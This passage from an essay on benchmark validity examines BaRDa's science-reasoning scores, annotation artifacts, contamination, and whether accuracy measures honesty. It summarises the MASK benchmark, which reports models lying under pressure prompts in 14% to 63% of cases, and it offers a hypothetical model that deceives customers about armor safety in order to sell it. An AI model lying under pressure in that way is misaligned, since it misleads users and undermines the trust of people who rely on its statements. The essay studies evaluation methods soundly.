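Even the first claim needs careful wording, because "right" means only that GPT-4 agreed with the gold labels, some of which look wrong. BaRDa's scoring also doesn't check GPT-4's reasons, and a score is no evidence about the parts of a piece of work that nobody checked, as *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) points out.

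Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply Kane's approach to machine learning and give three conditions that justify the step to similar items. The test items must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from the same pool, and there must be enough of them. BaRDa has enough inferences to keep the margin of sampling error to about 1.5 points, but it doesn't meet the second condition. Clark and colleagues chose the crowdsourced inferences on which raters agreed most. They also took the 500 EntailmentBank inferences from the first 177 explanations in that collection, so many share a topic. (This also means that they can't all be the top steps of their explanations, as the paper says elsewhere.)

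"Similar items" therefore has to mean short science inferences on which people readily agree. GPT-4 was much less reliable when Weir and colleagues tested it on less carefully selected inferences under a stricter standard.

Scores can change even when researchers copy the original method closely. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet, a test of image classification, by following its makers' procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they collected the images. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are stronger evidence of which model is better than of how often a model is right. BaRDa scores are weaker evidence even for rankings, because whether GPT-4 or davinci scores higher depends on the mix of item types.

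### Other explanations for a good score

A model can score well for reasons that have little to do with the ability in question. For example, the wording of a test item may reveal the answer. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple program to label entailment pairs after reading only the hypothesis. It labeled 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI correctly. Always giving the most common label would have scored 34% on SNLI.

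This worked because the crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses had predictable habits. To write a contradiction, they often added "nobody" or "no", or said that someone was sleeping. To write an entailment, they replaced "dog" with "animal". Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment of "Two dogs are running through a field".

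Gururangan and colleagues then split the test into easy pairs, which the program had labelled correctly, and hard pairs, which it had labelled incorrectly. The best of three full systems got 93.4% of the easy SNLI pairs right but 72.7% of the hard ones. They took this as a sign that the systems relied heavily on the clues. But a system that relied only on the clues would have got almost none of the hard pairs right, so the best system must also have used the premises or other information.

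Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues ran the same kind of check on ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018). Their program beat the most-common-label baseline on six of them. SciTail, whose hypotheses come from science questions, is the closest of the ten to BaRDa. The program scored 66.6% on it, while the baseline scored 60.0% and the best full system scored 77.3%. The program therefore achieved more than a third of the best system's gain over the baseline without using the premises. Some of the program's gain may come from knowledge rather than quirks of wording, because a true science statement is more likely than a false one to have a text that supports it.

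Clark and colleagues don't report a hypothesis-only check for BaRDa, but the way they built it rules out the most obvious clue, which is where each hypothesis came from. A program might learn to recognise the three sources by their style, or by whether the hypothesis is true, but this would not raise its score. All 500 EntailmentBank inferences are good. If half of Entailer's 1,000 are good, as the paper's figures suggest, then so are 787 of GPT-3's 1,500. At least half of the inferences from every source would then be good, so the program could do no better than answer yes every time, for the usual 59.6%.

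Subtler clues could remain, especially in the premises, most of which language models wrote. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, had three models write hypotheses under SNLI's instructions. Classifiers given only these hypotheses were right 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% for hypotheses written by people. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. The equivalent check for BaRDa would be to give a classifier only the premises.

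All of these programs learned the clues from thousands of labelled examples. GPT-4's BaRDa prompt contained ten examples, which is probably too few to learn such clues from. Giveaway wording is therefore a more serious concern for a system trained specifically on BaRDa, or one whose general training data included it.

Such exposure could also explain a good score. BaRDa has been public since 2023, so any newer model may have been trained on the items and their labels. Even GPT-4 may have been trained on ARC, QASC and EntailmentBank, which supplied many of the hypotheses. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items private and including a "canary string", a unique piece of text that developers can search for in their training data. Outsiders usually can't search the training data, so their best check is to write new items by the same method. A lower score on the new items would suggest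 exposure, but they may instead be harder, as the dispute over GSM-Symbolic showed.

The prompt can also raise or lower a score. For example, most of the worked examples in BaRDa's inference prompt have the answer yes, which might bias a model toward yes. To check this, a tester can vary the wording, balance the examples, let the model reason first and report the range of scores. Bean and colleagues also advise checking any program that extracts answers from replies. One that searches for "yes" or "no", as BaRDa's does, could easily misread a reply such as "Yes, if no other metal is present."

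### From science sentences to science and reasoning

Even if none of these explanations holds and GPT-4 would score about 87% on similar statements, we can conclude that it knows general science only if the statements cover general science. Nobody sampled BaRDa's statements from a curriculum, so some topics may hardly appear. Accepting a sentence is also easier than producing the fact, as WikiProfile showed for names and dates. The scores fit the narrower claim that GPT-4 recognised most elementary science statements of this kind.

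The claim that GPT-4 reasons well goes further beyond the evidence. Reynolds describes the difficulty using the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about induction. Every emerald that people have examined so far is green. The same observations fit the odd rule that emeralds are green if people examine them before a certain date and blue otherwise. The evidence can't distinguish the two rules, though they disagree about the next emerald. In the same way, at least three descriptions fit a good score on BaRDa:

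- The model judges whether conclusions follow from premises.
- It judges this for two or three short sentences about school science.
- It recognises arguments that sound like good explanations.

To find out which description is best, a tester needs items for which the descriptions predict different answers, such as arguments that sound good but whose conclusions don't follow, rather than more items of the same kind. BaRDa has some of these in its TF items, where every sentence is true but the inference is bad. GPT-4 accepted 58% of them, which counts against the first description. The small entailment classifier came within a few points of GPT-4 on BaRDa, so a score near 80% doesn't require general reasoning ability.

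Even if BaRDa's reasoning score predicted scores on other tests, we could use it only to forecast those scores, not to claim that GPT-4 reasons well in general.

### Do the scores measure truthfulness and honesty?

Clark and colleagues write that their two accuracy scores "can be seen as indirectly measuring" the truthfulness and honesty of an AI system. They take the two terms from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, who define them together with a third. For every statement $S$,

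$$
\begin{aligned}
&\text{Truthful:} && \text{the system states } S \Rightarrow S \text{ is true}\\
&\text{Honest:} && \text{the system states } S \Rightarrow \text{it believes } S\\
&\text{Undeluded:} && \text{the system believes } S \Rightarrow S \text{ is true}
\end{aligned}
$$

An honest system is also truthful unless it is deluded, in which case it sincerely says false things. In practice, Evans and colleagues also call a system truthful if it rarely states falsehoods.

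Clark and colleagues argue that factual accuracy measures truthfulness directly, because a truthful system's statements are correct. They count a system as honest if it correctly reports what its beliefs imply. They reason that a system that really believed that birds can fly, and also believed that sparrows and eagles are birds, would say that sparrows and eagles can fly. If it denied such consequences, there would be little point in saying that it believed the original statement.

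The argument for truthfulness holds only for the questions on the test. BaRDa's prompt requires a yes or no answer, but a truthful system in Evans and colleagues' sense is always allowed to decline to answer. A model that knows little and says so could be more truthful in ordinary use than one that knows a lot and guesses at the rest, yet it would score lower on BaRDa.

The argument for honesty has a bigger gap, because reasoning accuracy doesn't depend on the model's beliefs. The model only has to judge whether a conclusion would follow *if* the premises were true. A model that accepts the inference from "dogs are birds" to "dogs can fly" is scored as correct without believing either statement. BaRDa's consistency score would support the argument better, since it compares the model's own answers about premises and conclusions.

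But even perfect consistency wouldn't show that a model is honest, because a model can hold correct beliefs and assert something else. For example, a model selling metal armor for a company might tell customers that metal doesn't conduct electricity, so the armor is safe in a thunderstorm. These claims are consistent with each other but contradict what the model believes. Conversely, a model that sincerely states its beliefs can be inconsistent because it misses a consequence of them, which is a failure of reasoning rather than honesty.

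We can only measure a model's honesty if its answers are somewhat consistent, though consistency isn't itself a measure of honesty. If a model's answers about birds contradict each other, we can't tell what it believes about birds, so we can't tell whether a particular statement about them is a lie.

Evans and colleagues had doubts about testing AI systems for honesty. It is unclear what counts as a belief in an AI system, and a developer could deliberately build one whose beliefs are hard to identify. Training may also lead a system to believe a falsehood if it is rewarded both for stating that falsehood and for saying only what it believes. They therefore proposed holding AI systems to a standard of truthfulness, which an evaluator can check against the world. They also defined an AI "lie" without mentioning belief, as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit with little or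 no regard for its truth.

### MASK: comparing what a model says with what it believes

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty by asking a model about the same fact under different conditions. Each of the 1,500 examples concerns a claim with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020 (11.4%). A human-written pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false answer would serve some goal. In separate conversations, the model answers three neutral prompts about the same fact. For yes/no claims, it also answers two related questions, to check whether its answers agree.

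If the neutral answers are consistent, MASK treats them as the model's belief. It measures accuracy by comparing that belief with the truth, and counts a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the belief. If the poverty rate was 11.4% but a model believes it was 9%, the model is inaccurate but honest when it says 9%, and lying when it says 11.4%, even though that figure is correct.

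BaRDa's factual questions, such as "Is it true that metal conducts electricity?", resemble MASK's neutral prompts because they give a model no reason to contradict its beliefs. BaRDa can therefore help to measure beliefs, but it has no second condition in which a model might answer dishonestly.

The table shows five of the 30 models that Ren and colleagues tested. The "neither" column, calculated from their figures, covers cases where the model evaded the question or had no consistent belief. The last column leaves those cases out.

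| | Accuracy (%) | Honest (%) | Lied (%) | Neither (%) | Lies as a share of honest answers and lies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.2 | 47.6 | 26.6 | 25.8 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 21.8 | 44.5 | 33.7 | 67 |
| Grok 2 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 63.0 | 22.8 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.1 | 21.6 | 28.0 | 50.4 | 56 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.0 | 13.9 | 13.1 | 73.0 | 49 |

Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B were almost equally accurate, but Grok 2 lied more than twice as often. We could not have predicted from their accuracy which of the two was more honest.

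Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute, with a rank correlation of 0.87. The honesty score, which is the share of examples without a lie, fell, with a correlation of −0.60. But a model can also score well on honesty by evading or by having no consistent belief to contradict. This is the main reason the small Llama 3.2 1B scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 86.9 compared with 73.4. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples where a model had no belief, the correlation stayed negative but was weaker. On a stricter test, which ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a single lie as a failure, leaving out those examples removed the correlation. Scale clearly improved accuracy in these models and didn't make them more honest, but the evidence that it made them less honest is weak.

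The lie rates also do not measure how often models lie in ordinary use, because Ren and colleagues kept a prompt in the dataset only if it had led an AI to respond deceptively, and otherwise reworked it. In some scenarios, the user asks the model to write disinformation or continue a misleading draft. The model then deceives possible readers, not the user, which some people would call excessive obedience rather than lying. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not check for it in each reply.

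Two checks support their method. Hand labels agreed with the automatic verdicts on 86.4% of 150 sampled examples. When the researchers later asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, in a way meant to remove the pressure, its answers matched the verdicts 83.6% of the time. Roughly one verdict in seven is therefore open to dispute, so small differences between models mean little, but this much disagreement can't explain a 35-point gap.

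These results cover models from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes a project to repeat the test on newer models, using the same comparison between neutral and pressure prompts. The distinction between accuracy and honesty doesn't depend on how any particular model scores.

### How benchmark makers support their claims

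Bean and colleagues' review shows how often the makers of language model benchmarks provide the kinds of evidence Kane's approach requires. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini left 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

- 78.2% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only about 41% of all the papers therefore had a widely accepted definition.
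- 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.
- 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. The reviewers counted generously here, and accepted, for example, a suggestion by a benchmark's makers that their design better captured what users want.

The percentages are approximate because many of the questions required judgement. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences.

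Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to state the scope of what they measure and acknowledge what they exclude. They add that it can help to say what a contested term does not cover, for example that repeating a memorised answer isn't reasoning. Clark and colleagues follow this advice better than many. They define entailment, name the five classes that BaRDa omits and warn about noisy labels. But they don't follow all of it, since their paper gives no margins of error, mentions no private items and leaves the caveats about scope until near the end, well after suggesting that the scores can measure honesty.

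### Two reports of the same result

Here is how someone might overstate GPT-4's result:

> GPT-4 knows 87% of general science and reasons correctly 79% of the time, so it has overtaken GPT-3. Its 93% consistency shows that it is honest.

The evidence supports a longer and less exciting report:

In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with the gold labels on 87.1% of BaRDa's 9,000 short science statements and 79.2% of its 3,000 inferences. It gave one-word answers after seeing ten examples. Always answering yes would have scored 74.2% on the statements and 59.6% on the inferences. GPT-4 accepted 58% of the bad inferences whose sentences were all true. It scored higher than GPT-3 davinci on inferences, but the gap was too small to show which model was better. BaRDa favours inferences on which people agreed, and leaves out encyclopedic facts, longer passages, arithmetic, probability and strict deduction. It also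 does not test whether GPT-4 says what it believes under pressure.

The reports differ in several ways:

- **"Knows 87% of general science"** treats the items as a fair sample of science. The second report gives the kind and number of statements, and the score for always saying yes shows how little of the 87.1% requires knowledge.
- **"Reasons correctly 79% of the time"** turns agreement on one kind of inference into a rate for all reasoning. It also hides the type of item on which GPT-4 did worse than chance.
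- **"Has overtaken GPT-3"** relies on a difference of 1.2 points.
- **"Shows that it is honest"** confuses answers that fit together with answers that match beliefs. The much weaker curie had a consistency of 98.1%.

The second report begins with the year because it could still mislead a reader who took it as a description of current models.

### What a low score can support

A low score also supports only a narrow claim. GPT-3.5 scored 58.1% on good inferences that contained a false sentence, which shows only how it answered these items with this prompt. It doesn't show that GPT-3.5 couldn't reason about imaginary situations, because the model may have misunderstood the instruction or needed more than a one-word answer.

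Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a similar problem in sociology. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers submitted 160 models that used data from more than 4,200 families to predict how children's lives would look at 15. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best models scored 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether an adult would lose a job. These low scores would show that nobody can predict such outcomes only if there were also enough data, a sufficiently varied set of models, and survey questions that covered everything relevant.

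To argue that a language model lacks an ability, a tester also has to rule out other reasons for failure. They can try several prompts, let the model reason before answering, give it more examples and check the items it got wrong by hand. GPT-4o got 5 of 100 difficult syllogisms right with one prompt and 87 with another. Running the test many times also helps. Bean and colleagues mention an experiment by Phuong and colleagues in which the best results came from answers that the models rarely gave, so the models could do the tasks but usually did not. The usual result matters most to someone who needs a reliable tool, but the rare success may matter more to someone who wants to know whether a model could do something dangerous.
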